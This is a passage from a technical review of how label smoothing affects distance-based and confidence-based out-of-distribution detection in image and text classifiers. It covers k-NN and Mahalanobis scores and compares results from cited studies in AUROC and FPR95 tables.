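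The constraint also counteracts the tightening expected from smoothing. If two photographs of shirts differ greatly in their pixels, the lower limit keeps their embeddings apart, so complete neural collapse is impossible. Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning, and a dark shirt may be farther in pixels from a pale shirt than from a dark bag. A strict lower limit could therefore keep inliers and outliers at similar distances. Combining smoothing with a looser limit might preserve some of both benefits, but that combination would need its own test.

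### Outliers that share the learned features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) discuss the general form of this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, while the task is to detect whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn features that are unusual exactly when the input comes from a different distribution.

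As a demonstration, they trained an 18-layer network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as outliers. Dogs have most of the features that distinguish a cat from a truck, and their embeddings overlapped heavily with those of cats. A score based on the distance to the nearest class, adjusted for the spread of the classes, had an AUROC of 0.537. If smoothing drew the cat embeddings in such a network together, the dog embeddings should contract with them. Both radii would then shrink by a similar factor, and detection would stay close to chance.

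This should be more likely when outliers are more similar to the training classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to confuse very similar new classes with known ones at high confidence. The familiarity hypothesis suggests the same, since an outlier with all the familiar features can't be detected by their absence.

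Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem lies in the embeddings by training a linear classifier to separate inliers from outliers, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector does not have. They treat the classifier's remaining error as irreducible for any score computed from those embeddings. With difficult outliers for ImageNet, this error was still over 5% in the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data.

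The test allows only a linear boundary, so this error is not necessarily irreducible. If outliers lie in the middle of a ring of clusters, no straight line separates them from the clusters, but a nearest-neighbour distance does so easily. Dietterich and Guyer's plots suggest something like this arrangement. The dogs are a stronger example, because the overlap itself causes the error there.

Even when the embeddings contain the difference between inliers and outliers, a distance score may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues repeated the distance test using only the main directions of variation in a mixture of inliers and outliers, and AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. The best directions depended on the outliers, and those chosen for one set of images made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals.

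Training never includes the outliers, so they don't affect which directions smoothing contracts. Smoothing should make outliers stand out more where it reduces variation they share with inliers. But if it suppresses a feature that would have set an outlier apart and isn't needed to distinguish the classes, it should bring that outlier closer to the inliers. The same smoothed network could therefore become better at detecting one kind of outlier and worse at detecting another.

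## Whether smoothing improves distance-based detection in small networks

Bahri and colleagues tested their k-NN detector on 31 pairs of datasets, with hard labels and with smoothing at 0.1. Smoothing raised AUROC in 26 pairs and lowered it in five. On average, AUROC rose by 0.04, but about four fifths of that gain came from two of the five training datasets.

### One score from several layers

The detector measures the distance to the nearest training example at several layers and combines the results. Distances at one layer may typically be ten times those at another, so the detector first divides each by the usual distance at its layer:

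1. Store the embeddings of all training images at each layer.
2. For each training image, measure the k-NN radius among the other training images, and average these radii over the training set. The image itself has to be left out, because with k = 1 it would be its own nearest neighbour at distance 0.
3. For a new image, divide its k-NN radius at each layer by that layer's average.
4. Average the scaled radii over the layers.

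With L layers, $h_\ell(x)$ for the embedding of image x at layer ℓ, $X_\ell$ for the training embeddings there and $\bar r_\ell$ for the average from step 2, the outlier score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{r_k(h_\ell(x);\,X_\ell)}{\bar r_\ell}$$

Suppose the averages at three layers are 4, 2 and 0.5, and a new image has radii of 6, 2 and 2. The scaled radii are 1.5, 1 and 4, so the score is about 2.2. The image is most unusual at the third layer, although its largest raw distance is at the first.

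If smoothing halves every distance at a layer, it halves both the radius and the average, so the score stays the same. But smoothing can also change a layer's influence on the combined score. If it cuts the average distance between neighbouring training images to a quarter but only halves the radii of new images, inliers and outliers alike, the scaled radii at that layer double, and so does its influence. The combined AUROC can therefore change even if no single layer separates inliers from outliers any better. This change in influence doesn't affect single-layer results.

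### The networks and the competing detectors

For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, Bahri and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 256 units per layer for 20 epochs. For SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they trained LeNet5 for 10 epochs. The score combined three layers of the first network and the four dense layers of LeNet5, including the logits in both cases. They fixed k at 1 and the smoothing strength at 0.1 throughout, because tuning either would have required example outliers, which they assumed a real user would not have.

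They compared the k-NN score with five other detectors:

- The maximum softmax probability served as the control.
- Robust Deep k-NN, by Papernot and McDaniel, looks at the class labels of the 50 nearest training examples at each layer and flags an image when those labels disagree.
- DeConf, by Hsu and colleagues, trains a modified output layer that splits the network's confidence into two parts.
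- A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the training embeddings.
- An isolation forest scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest.

The support vector machine and the isolation forest used the same layers as the k-NN score and combined them in the same way, so comparing them with it tests whether the nearest-neighbour distance itself matters. It seems to matter, since the k-NN score with smoothing beat the support vector machine in all 31 pairs and the isolation forest in 29.

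### Where smoothing raised AUROC

Each cell below gives the AUROC of the k-NN score with hard labels, then with smoothing. The first table covers the three-layer networks. EMNIST here is another collection of handwritten digits.

| Outliers | Trained on MNIST | Trained on Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0.966 → 0.950 | 0.983 → 0.993 |
| KMNIST | 0.985 → 0.984 | 0.962 → 0.989 |
| MNIST | – | 0.969 → 0.997 |
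| Fashion MNIST | 0.954 → 0.968 | – |
| Test images mirrored | 0.871 → 0.914 | 0.698 → 0.730 |
| Test images upside down | 0.840 → 0.883 | 0.875 → 0.915 |

The second covers LeNet5. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Outliers | Trained on SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.857 → 0.906 | 0.764 → 0.780 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 → 0.855 | – | 0.605 → 0.692 |
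| CIFAR-100 | 0.755 → 0.876 | 0.573 → 0.598 | 0.607 → 0.689 |
| ImageNet | 0.723 → 0.852 | 0.562 → 0.588 | 0.598 → 0.684 |
| Omniglot | 0.958 → 0.977 | 0.980 → 0.960 | 0.899 → 0.910 |
| SVHN | – | 0.384 → 0.381 | 0.441 → 0.520 |
| Test images mirrored | 0.580 → 0.683 | 0.513 → 0.512 | 0.503 → 0.504 |
| Test images upside down | 0.573 → 0.648 | 0.580 → 0.594 | 0.696 → 0.738 |

Smoothing improved detection most when the network was trained on house numbers and the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs. With hard labels, the detector ranked 28% of the inlier–outlier pairs in the wrong order, and smoothing cut that to about 15%.

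Most of the gains are too large to be chance, and the losses are small. Bahri and colleagues ran each entry five times and report a median standard error of 0.0071. If two results both have that error, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.01. Nineteen of the 26 gains are more than twice that standard error, while the largest loss, 0.020 for Omniglot against CIFAR-10, is about twice it.

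The 31 pairs are not independent tests, because they share five training datasets and many of the outliers are alike. For example, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all contain photographs of everyday objects, and their results are almost identical within each network. Two of the mirrored pairs test very little, because a mirrored face or truck is still an ordinary face or truck, and a good detector should get an AUROC near 0.5.

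AUROC might drop on EMNIST because these outliers share the learned features. Smoothing should then pull the EMNIST digits towards the training clusters along with new MNIST digits. But this explanation is shaky, because an AUROC of 0.966 with hard labels means the network already mapped the two collections to quite different places.

Averaging over the outliers for each training dataset gives a better idea of where smoothing matters, and how distance compares with confidence:

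| Training dataset | k-NN, hard labels | k-NN, smoothing | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.923 | 0.940 | 0.848 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.624 |
| SVHN | 0.738 | 0.828 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.622 | 0.630 | 0.582 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.677 | 0.583 |

On the two simplest datasets, the k-NN score easily beat the maximum softmax probability without smoothing. On SVHN, it did worse than softmax with hard labels and better with smoothing. For CIFAR-10 photographs in the SVHN network, smoothing improved the k-NN result by 0.133, which put it only 0.034 ahead of softmax, the simplest alternative, at 0.821. Robust Deep k-NN did better than both, at 0.873.

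Across the 31 pairs, the k-NN score beat the maximum softmax probability 18 times with hard labels and 24 times with smoothing. The six extra wins all come from three sets of everyday photographs, tested on the SVHN and CelebA networks. With smoothing, the k-NN score had the highest AUROC of all the methods compared in 17 pairs.

LeNet5 gained 0.09 on average when trained on SVHN but only 0.008 when trained on CIFAR-10, with the same design and number of epochs. This may be because ten epochs were enough for house numbers to form clusters that smoothing could tighten, but too few for the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10. Measuring NC1 in both networks would test this.

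### When outliers lie closer than inliers

In the network trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers were farther from the training data than new CIFAR-10 photographs in only 38% of pairs, so distance usually ranked the two in the wrong order. On the same two datasets, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.725 and the isolation forest scored 0.677.

With Omniglot characters as the outliers, smoothing instead lowered the same network's k-NN score, from 0.980 with hard labels to 0.960. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.356 because the network mostly assigned higher confidence to the characters than to real photographs.

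Both results would make sense if house numbers have short embeddings and Omniglot characters have long ones. Apart from the constants $b_k$, doubling an embedding doubles the gaps between its logits. An image that activates the network weakly has a short embedding, so its logits are close together and its confidence is low. It also lies near the centre, and if the class clusters are loose enough to overlap there, it has training examples close by. An image that activates the network strongly gets high confidence and lies far out, where there may be no training examples. This explanation is a guess, but measuring the embedding lengths could test it.

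If this explanation is right, smoothing could improve detection of house numbers only by tightening the classes enough to empty the centre. The AUROC went from 0.384 to 0.381, so that didn't happen in this network. A larger network trained for longer may not have the problem. Ray reports an average AUROC of 0.897 for a nearest-neighbour baseline on CIFAR-10 across three kinds of outlier, including house numbers, using an 18-layer network trained for up to 100 epochs.

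### Results for single layers

Bahri and colleagues also ran the detector on one layer at a time, for seven pairs. In the Fashion MNIST network, smoothing raised AUROC at all three layers for all three sets of outliers, by between 0.003 and 0.046. The CelebA network was less consistent:

| Outliers | All four layers | Logits | Penultimate layer | Two before the logits | Three before the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
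| CIFAR-100 | 0.607 → 0.689 | 0.472 → 0.565 | 0.722 → 0.755 | 0.638 → 0.692 | 0.583 → 0.560 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.605 → 0.692 | 0.474 → 0.566 | 0.717 → 0.760 | 0.641 → 0.699 | 0.606 → 0.583 |
| ImageNet | 0.598 → 0.684 | 0.475 → 0.566 | 0.709 → 0.750 | 0.622 → 0.682 | 0.583 → 0.566 |
| Omniglot | 0.899 → 0.910 | 0.586 → 0.658 | 0.959 → 0.956 | 0.964 → 0.959 | 0.993 → 0.990 |

A uniform contraction can't produce any of these changes, because AUROC at a single layer doesn't depend on the scale of the distances. In 19 of the 25 comparisons across both networks, smoothing must have shortened the distances of some inliers relative to those of some outliers. These 19 comparisons are the study's best evidence of unequal contraction outside the two pairs with histograms.

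How well AUROC reflects changes in distance depends on how much the two groups overlapped before smoothing. At the logits of the Fashion MNIST network, with KMNIST as the outliers, smoothing cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7.3% to 2.7%. The other 93% or so were already in the right order, so AUROC barely reflects how far apart those images moved. At the penultimate layer of the CelebA network, the groups overlapped much more, so a change in most of the distances would have shown up in AUROC. There, AUROC rose by 0.033 to 0.043 for everyday photographs and fell by 0.003 for Omniglot.

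At the earliest of the four layers, smoothing lowered AUROC for every set of outliers. The drop was negligible for Omniglot but around 0.02 for each set of photographs, so outliers seem to have moved slightly closer relative to inliers. Smoothing can therefore have opposite effects on the same images at different layers of one network.

The CelebA results also show that the choice of layer can matter more than smoothing. With CIFAR-100 outliers, the penultimate layer of the hard-label network alone scored 0.722, higher than the 0.689 of the smoothed network with all four layers combined. Smoothing added 0.082 to the combined score but only 0.033 to the penultimate layer's score. Part of the gain in the combined score may come from the logits, which scored slightly worse than chance under hard labels and lowered the average.

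Bahri and colleagues found that no single layer was always best, although the penultimate layer did fairly well across the datasets. In the CelebA network, the earliest layer worked best for Omniglot. A user who doesn't know what the outliers will look like can't pick the best layer in advance, which is a reason to combine layers.

### Smoothing strength and the number of neighbours

Bahri and colleagues varied the smoothing strength, α, for four pairs of datasets. AUROC mostly rose with α up to some point and then declined. The best value depended on the network and the data, but 0.1 worked reasonably well in most cases. AUROC had to decline eventually because at α = 1 every image has the same uniform target, so the labels contain no class information that would lead the network to form clusters.

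The number of neighbours made little difference. For MNIST against Fashion MNIST and SVHN against CIFAR-10, AUROC fell slightly but steadily as k grew, with and without smoothing. The theorems about the k-NN radius apply only when k is very large, so they don't cover the small values of k at which the detector works best.

Bahri and colleagues mention *self-distillation* as another way to get the same effect. This method repeatedly retrains a network on its own predictions, which, like smoothed labels, give the wrong classes some probability. They report early evidence that it works by a mechanism similar to that of smoothing, but they give no numbers and leave the study to future work.

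### How far the results can be trusted

The comparison between hard labels and smoothing is fair. Bahri and colleagues used the same architectures, training settings and detector for both, and didn't tune α or k to the outliers. For networks like these, there is good evidence that smoothing usually improves detection with the k-NN score.

The evidence is much weaker for the networks people use now. LeNet5 is a small network from the 1990s, and no training dataset in the study has more than ten classes. Training also lasted only 10 or 20 epochs, whereas *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* used 800 to study neural collapse. Longer training tightens the classes even with hard labels, so smoothing could then have less to add, or it could pull outliers into the clusters.

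The comparison with the maximum softmax probability is harder to interpret because Bahri and colleagues give one softmax figure per pair and don't state whether the network was trained with smoothed or hard labels. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smoothing worsened detection at every strength tried, and more so as α increased. If the control used smoothed networks, smoothing may have weakened it, and distance might win fewer than 24 comparisons against a hard-label control.

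The computer science bibliography DBLP lists the 2021 preprint by Bahri and colleagues without a conference or journal. No exact replication seems to exist. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) report the closest later test in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They added smoothing when training an 18-layer network on 200 ImageNet classes, and the AUROC of their k-NN score changed by at most one percentage point.

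## Distance-based detection in larger networks

Bahri and colleagues found an improvement in small networks, but there is little sign of it in larger ones. Xiong and colleagues' controlled test showed almost no change. Most other results come from public networks, whose training differs in much more than smoothing strength. These results still show how well distance scores work at this scale, and the scores' formulas show which effects of smoothing could matter.

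### Nearest neighbours among unit-length embeddings

Rescaling every embedding to length 1, as Sun and colleagues do, puts them all on a sphere. The distance between two rescaled embeddings then depends only on the angle θ between them:

$$\|\hat u - \hat v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

For example, u = (3, 4) has length 5 and v = (8, 6) has length 10. Rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

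| Change | u and v | Raw distance | Unit-length distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) and (8, 6) | 5.39 | 0.28 |
| Halve both vectors | (1.5, 2) and (4, 3) | 2.69 | 0.28 |
| Make v as short as u | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| Halve the angle between them | (3, 4) and (7.07, 7.07) | 5.10 | 0.14 |

The shorter embeddings that smoothing produces therefore don't affect a detector that scales embeddings to unit length. Only the smaller angles affect it, and they barely change the raw distance in this example.

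Label smoothing makes angles within a class smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured a 23% drop in 1 − cos θ within classes, which by the formula above shortens the typical distance on the sphere by about 12%. They didn't measure outliers, so this figure doesn't show that in-distribution inputs and outliers contract by different amounts.

Rescaling embeddings to unit length also rules out one possible cause of unequal contraction, clusters moving inwards towards outliers near the centre, because no embedding is near the centre after rescaling. An outlier at right angles to the training examples lies √2 from them, whether or not smoothing has shortened their embeddings. But if a class lies around (10, 0) and an outlier that activates the same features weakly has the embedding (1, 0), rescaling puts the outlier in the middle of the class.

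Despite this risk, rescaling lowered FPR95 to 38.5% when Sun and colleagues tested it on a 50-layer ImageNet network. They report this as a 61.05% improvement. Whether that figure is relative or in percentage points, the detector must have accepted about 99% of outliers without rescaling, more than the 95% that random guessing would accept.

Sun and colleagues explain that inliers had longer embeddings than outliers, so inliers could lie far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

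This effect may differ in size in ordinary classifiers, because Sun and colleagues trained the network in this test with a supervised contrastive loss. That loss compares the directions of embeddings, so it does little to keep their lengths similar.

They also trained a 50-layer network with cross-entropy and compared several scores on it. They used k = 1,000, roughly the number of training images in an ImageNet class, so the k-NN radius reflects the spread of a whole class more than the distance to the closest image. The last column gives the k-NN result for the contrastive network:

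| Outliers | Maximum softmax probability | k-NN | k-NN, contrastive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, plants | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| SUN, scenes | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Places, scenes | 0.798 | 0.741 | 0.847 |
| Textures | 0.796 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| Average AUROC | 0.820 | 0.844 | 0.909 |

With cross-entropy, the k-NN score has the better average only because of the textures set. The contrastive network did better on the other three sets, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its more compact embeddings. Smoothing also makes classes more compact, so this result indirectly supports it. However, the contrastive network trained for 700 epochs and was also more accurate (79.1% against 75.1%), so compactness may not explain the whole improvement.

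Some out-of-distribution test sets also contain in-distribution objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 images from each of several outlier sets and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the texture images. For example, Places includes hayfields, although hay is an ImageNet class. When they removed such images, the FPR95 of a vision transformer on Places improved by 26.3% with a distance score and by 19.6% with the maximum softmax probability. Contaminated tests can therefore make distance scores look worse relative to confidence scores. As a cleaner test, they assembled NINCO, a set of 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image by hand.

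### The Mahalanobis distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* doesn't need stored training examples at test time. It summarises them by a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how examples spread around their own class means. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, define the distance from an embedding h to class c as

$$d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

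and the outlier score is the smallest of these distances. The inverse matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training examples vary little. If they typically vary by 2 along one axis and by 0.5 along another, independently, a deviation of 2 adds (2/2)² = 1 to the distance along the first axis and (2/0.5)² = 16 along the second.

Halving every embedding leaves all these distances unchanged, because the deviations and the typical spread both halve. As long as Σ has an inverse, the average distance from training examples to their own class means equals the number of dimensions of the embedding, so smoothing can't lower it.

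If smoothing tightens the classes, outliers' distances to them increase. Suppose smoothing halves the spread within classes in every direction but leaves the class means and an outlier in place. The outlier's distance to each class then becomes four times as large. A new inlier's distance stays the same if it moves inwards with the training examples, but grows if it does not.

Very tight classes could therefore make this score unreliable. As the training examples approach their class means, some of the variances in Σ become tiny, and dividing by them magnifies any extra scatter among new inliers. At complete collapse, Σ has no inverse. Smoothing could improve detection at first and then worsen it as collapse progresses, though this is an inference from the formula.

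### Why the length of an embedding matters

The Mahalanobis distance ignores a common change of scale, but it doesn't ignore differences in length between embeddings. Suppose one class has embeddings of length 10 that typically vary by 1 in some direction, while another has embeddings of length 2 that vary by 0.2 in the same direction. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52. The deviations then contribute as follows:

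| Image | Deviation | Contribution to the distance | After rescaling to unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the long class | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Typical member of the short class | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Outlier near the short class | 1 | 1.9 | about 20 |

The outlier deviates five times as much as a typical member of the short class, but without rescaling, its deviation is no larger than that of a typical member of the long class.

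Müller and Hein found this kind of mismatch in real networks. They measured how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared ones, where 0 means a perfect match, and the FPR95 on NINCO. All three networks below are transformers that learned from a larger version of ImageNet before training on the usual 1,000 classes:

| Network | Mismatch, raw | Mismatch, rescaled | FPR95, raw | FPR95, rescaled |
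|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" recipe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

In SwinV2, images with short embeddings got low outlier scores whether they were inliers or outliers. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short embeddings, so the detector can accept them as ordinary photographs. SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images with raw embeddings, and none with rescaled embeddings. A test counts as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of the images.

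Across 44 public ImageNet networks and five sets of outliers, rescaling lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped in 41 of the networks. The average FPR95 was 48.9% for the k-NN score and 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability. The rescaled Mahalanobis score beat the k-NN score in all 44 networks. Both use unit-length embeddings, so the difference comes from how they measure distance on the sphere.

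Müller and Hein also dispute that outliers generally have shorter embeddings. They found public networks in which some outliers had longer embeddings than inliers, and they argue that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. An explanation of label smoothing based on outliers lying near the centre may therefore not apply to every large network.

Label smoothing could itself make embedding lengths more uniform within a class. If two embeddings of a class point in the same direction, the longer one usually has larger logit gaps. Smoothing sets the same target gaps for both, so the same length is optimal for both. This could improve the raw Mahalanobis score and leave less variation in length for rescaling to correct. Lengths could still differ between classes, because their templates may differ.

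### Distance and confidence on the same network

One of the 44 networks allows a partial test. It has 50 layers and an accuracy of 80.9%, the same as the network trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe in the study by Krumpl and colleagues. The two are probably the same network, in which case its training included label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix. The table compares it with a network of the same design trained contrastively. ViM is a detector that combines the embedding with the logits.

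| FPR95 by score | TorchVision 2 (probable), five sets | TorchVision 2 (probable), NINCO | Contrastive, five sets | Contrastive, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.0% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 60.6% |
| Maximum logit | 75.8% | 78.6% | 48.4% | 56.8% |
| k-NN | 67.8% | 83.7% | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| ViM | 53.1% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| Mahalanobis, raw | 49.5% | 69.9% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
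| Mahalanobis, rescaled | 52.0% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 59.6% |

In the network that was probably trained with label smoothing, both Mahalanobis scores beat both confidence scores, across the five test sets and on NINCO, which is one of the five. The k-NN score beat the maximum softmax probability across the five sets but did worse on NINCO alone. So even if smoothing damages confidence scores more than distance scores, the k-NN score isn't always better than the maximum softmax probability on a smoothed network.

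Rescaling made less difference in this network than in the contrastive one, as expected if label smoothing evens out lengths. But Mixup and CutMix could also even them out, and the contrastive loss may have made the lengths so uneven in the other network. *MahaVar* (2026) reports that rescaling cut the average FPR95 of a 50-layer ImageNet network from 83.9% to 45.1%. The benefit of rescaling therefore varies widely even within one network design.

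Krumpl and colleagues' wider study supports the advantage of distance-based detectors, though it can't isolate the effect of label smoothing. Strong regularisation hurt detectors that rely on the outputs or on particular activation patterns more than those based on the geometry of the embeddings. GEN, a score based on the output probabilities, was among the exceptions, and its detection performance hardly declined as training recipes became more accurate.

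Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, trained their own networks, a 50-layer one and a Swin transformer, on smaller datasets. Their k-NN score is the average cosine distance to the ten nearest training examples. It beat the maximum softmax probability in all six pairs of datasets on both networks, including these three:

| Training data → outliers | 50 layers, softmax | 50 layers, k-NN | Swin, softmax | Swin, k-NN |
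|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.939 | 0.969 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Fashion MNIST → MNIST | 0.737 | 0.945 | 0.914 | 0.995 |

Kuan and Mueller didn't vary label smoothing, but it could have added little in some of their tests. Their Swin transformer scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, so even perfect detection would add only 0.008. On the same pair, smoothing raised the score of Bahri and colleagues' small network by 0.025.

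There is more room for improvement on ImageNet, especially when outliers share features with a training class. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector overall, the raw Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Smoothing may help least with outliers this similar to a training class.

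### Why public networks can't isolate smoothing

Small changes in training can have large effects on distance scores. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 296 vision transformers. Some were pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, then briefly fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. With a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.01, detectors using the Mahalanobis score usually accepted about 0% of simple synthetic images as in-distribution. With a rate of 0.03, they always accepted at least 30%, although the two rates could give similar classification accuracy.

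A difference between two public networks could therefore come from the learning rate even if only one of them used smoothing. Matching the networks by accuracy wouldn't rule this out. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, has the same limitation where it relies on ready-made ImageNet networks.

The 296 networks include a group in which smoothing varies. Each network in this group started as a copy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and was then trained on ImageNet with random settings. About half the copies had no smoothing, and the rest had smoothing with a strength of up to 0.25. Mixup, learning rate and weight decay also varied, so a regression on all the settings could estimate the effect of smoothing, but Müller and Hein don't report one. Distance scores did no better than confidence scores in this group, with FPR95 often above 90%, so any benefit from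 smoothing would be hard to see.

A controlled test that varies only α should score each network with both raw and rescaled distances. An improvement only in the raw scores would suggest that changes in length caused it, while an improvement that remains after rescaling would have to come from angles.

### Text classifiers

Evidence from text suggests that the effect of class clusters depends on the kind of outlier. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, studied RoBERTa, a language model that has already learned from a large collection of text. They compared its embeddings before and after *fine-tuning*, which trains the model further to sort texts into particular classes. Their k-NN score uses unit-length embeddings, and the fine-tuning in this table uses cross-entropy:

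| Training data → outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → sentence pairs for testing inference (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Newsgroup posts → film reviews (IMDB) | 0.988 | 0.951 | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) → short ones (SST-2) | 0.967 | 0.865 | 21.0% | 74.1% |
| News categories → other news categories | 0.816 | 0.925 | 84.5% | 46.5% |

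Before fine-tuning, texts from each source formed their own cluster, so outliers from another source were easy to detect. Fine-tuning split the training data into one cluster per class, and outliers fell between these clusters. When the outliers were new categories from the same source, the original embeddings barely separated them from the inliers, and fine-tuning helped separate them.

More fine-tuning made it harder to detect texts from other sources. In one version, where the model first learned to fill in missing words in the newsgroup posts, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC against the inference texts fell from 0.955 after one epoch of fine-tuning to 0.919 after ten. If label smoothing makes class clusters form faster, it could make this decline start earlier. But the decline might instead come from the loss of features that identify a text's source, which smoothing may or may not affect.

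Fine-tuning with a contrastive loss, which also pulls each class together, gave nearly the same results as cross-entropy. On the newsgroup posts and inference texts, the k-NN AUROC was 0.923 with the contrastive loss and 0.922 without it. For the news categories, all eight published figures are identical under the two losses, which may be a copying error. Uppaal and colleagues didn't vary label smoothing, so their results show how class clusters can affect distance scores in text, but not how much smoothing would add.

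## Why smoothing harms detection based on the classifier's confidence

Several controlled experiments have tested how label smoothing affects detection based on confidence scores, and most found harm. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* compares 40-layer networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a range of smoothing strengths. The outliers include images of handwritten digits, clothing and scenes. The paper doesn't name its outlier score, but it follows the published code for outlier exposure, which normally uses the maximum softmax probability.

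AUROC kept falling as α rose, and in the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks it fell steeply once α passed the value that gave the best calibration. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

### Treating inliers as outliers

The paper explains the harm by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains a network on examples of outliers as well as inliers. If H(q, p) is the cross-entropy between a target q and the network's output p, and u is the uniform distribution over the classes, the two losses are

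$$\text{outlier exposure: } H(q, p_{in}) + \lambda H(u, p_{out})$$

$$\text{smoothing: } (1-\alpha)H(q, p_{in}) + \alpha H(u, p_{in})$$

Outlier exposure trains the network to give outliers a uniform output. Smoothing also pushes the output toward uniform, but on inliers, so the network partly learns to treat its training data as outliers.

This comparison is incomplete because smoothing still trains the classifier mostly towards the correct class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the best output for an inlier has a top probability of 0.91, far above the 0.1 that outlier exposure trains towards on outliers. The comparison explains why the classifier becomes less confident on inliers, but its confidence could still be higher on them than on outliers.

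The paper also uses distillation to test whether soft targets are harmful in general. Students detected outliers about as well as their teachers. A teacher trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.952 on clothing images, and a student with the same architecture reached 0.960 without training on any outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered the teacher's accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%, while the student reached 76.8%. Soft targets can therefore preserve good detection when they differ from image to image, whereas smoothing gives every image of a class the same target.

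### Which scores get worse

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared eight scores on six datasets. In most cases they trained a network on some of a dataset's classes and used the rest as outliers. For example, they trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the remaining four. The sixth dataset, PaddyDoctor, contains photographs of diseased rice leaves.

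For the five standard datasets, the table gives AUROC averaged over networks trained for 200 epochs. It also gives AUROC for 50-layer networks trained on the rice leaves. Entropy and GEN both use the output probabilities. ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing the energy score. The gradient norm is the size of a gradient.

| Score | Five datasets, hard labels | Five datasets, α = 0.1 | Rice leaves, hard labels | Rice leaves, α = 0.1 |
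|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.924 | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.811 |
| GEN | 0.890 | 0.866 | 0.925 | 0.809 |
| Maximum logit | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Energy | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.913 | 0.805 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.915 | 0.796 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.868 | 0.915 | 0.813 |
| Gradient norm | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.730 | 0.762 |

Smoothing worsened detection for seven of the eight scores in both settings. It improved detection with the gradient norm, but that score still did worse than the others. ViM was among the seven that got worse, so adding information from the embedding doesn't necessarily protect a detector. Xu and colleagues didn't test a score based on distance alone.

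On the five datasets, smoothing cost the maximum logit 0.027 and the maximum softmax probability only 0.007. The difference is clearer in FPR95, where lower is better. These figures come from longer training, over 600 epochs:

| Known classes → outliers | Maximum softmax probability, hard labels | Same, α = 0.1 | Maximum logit, hard labels | Same, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → other digits | 4.2% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
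| SVHN → other digits | 29.1% | 20.4% | 19.1% | 20.3% |
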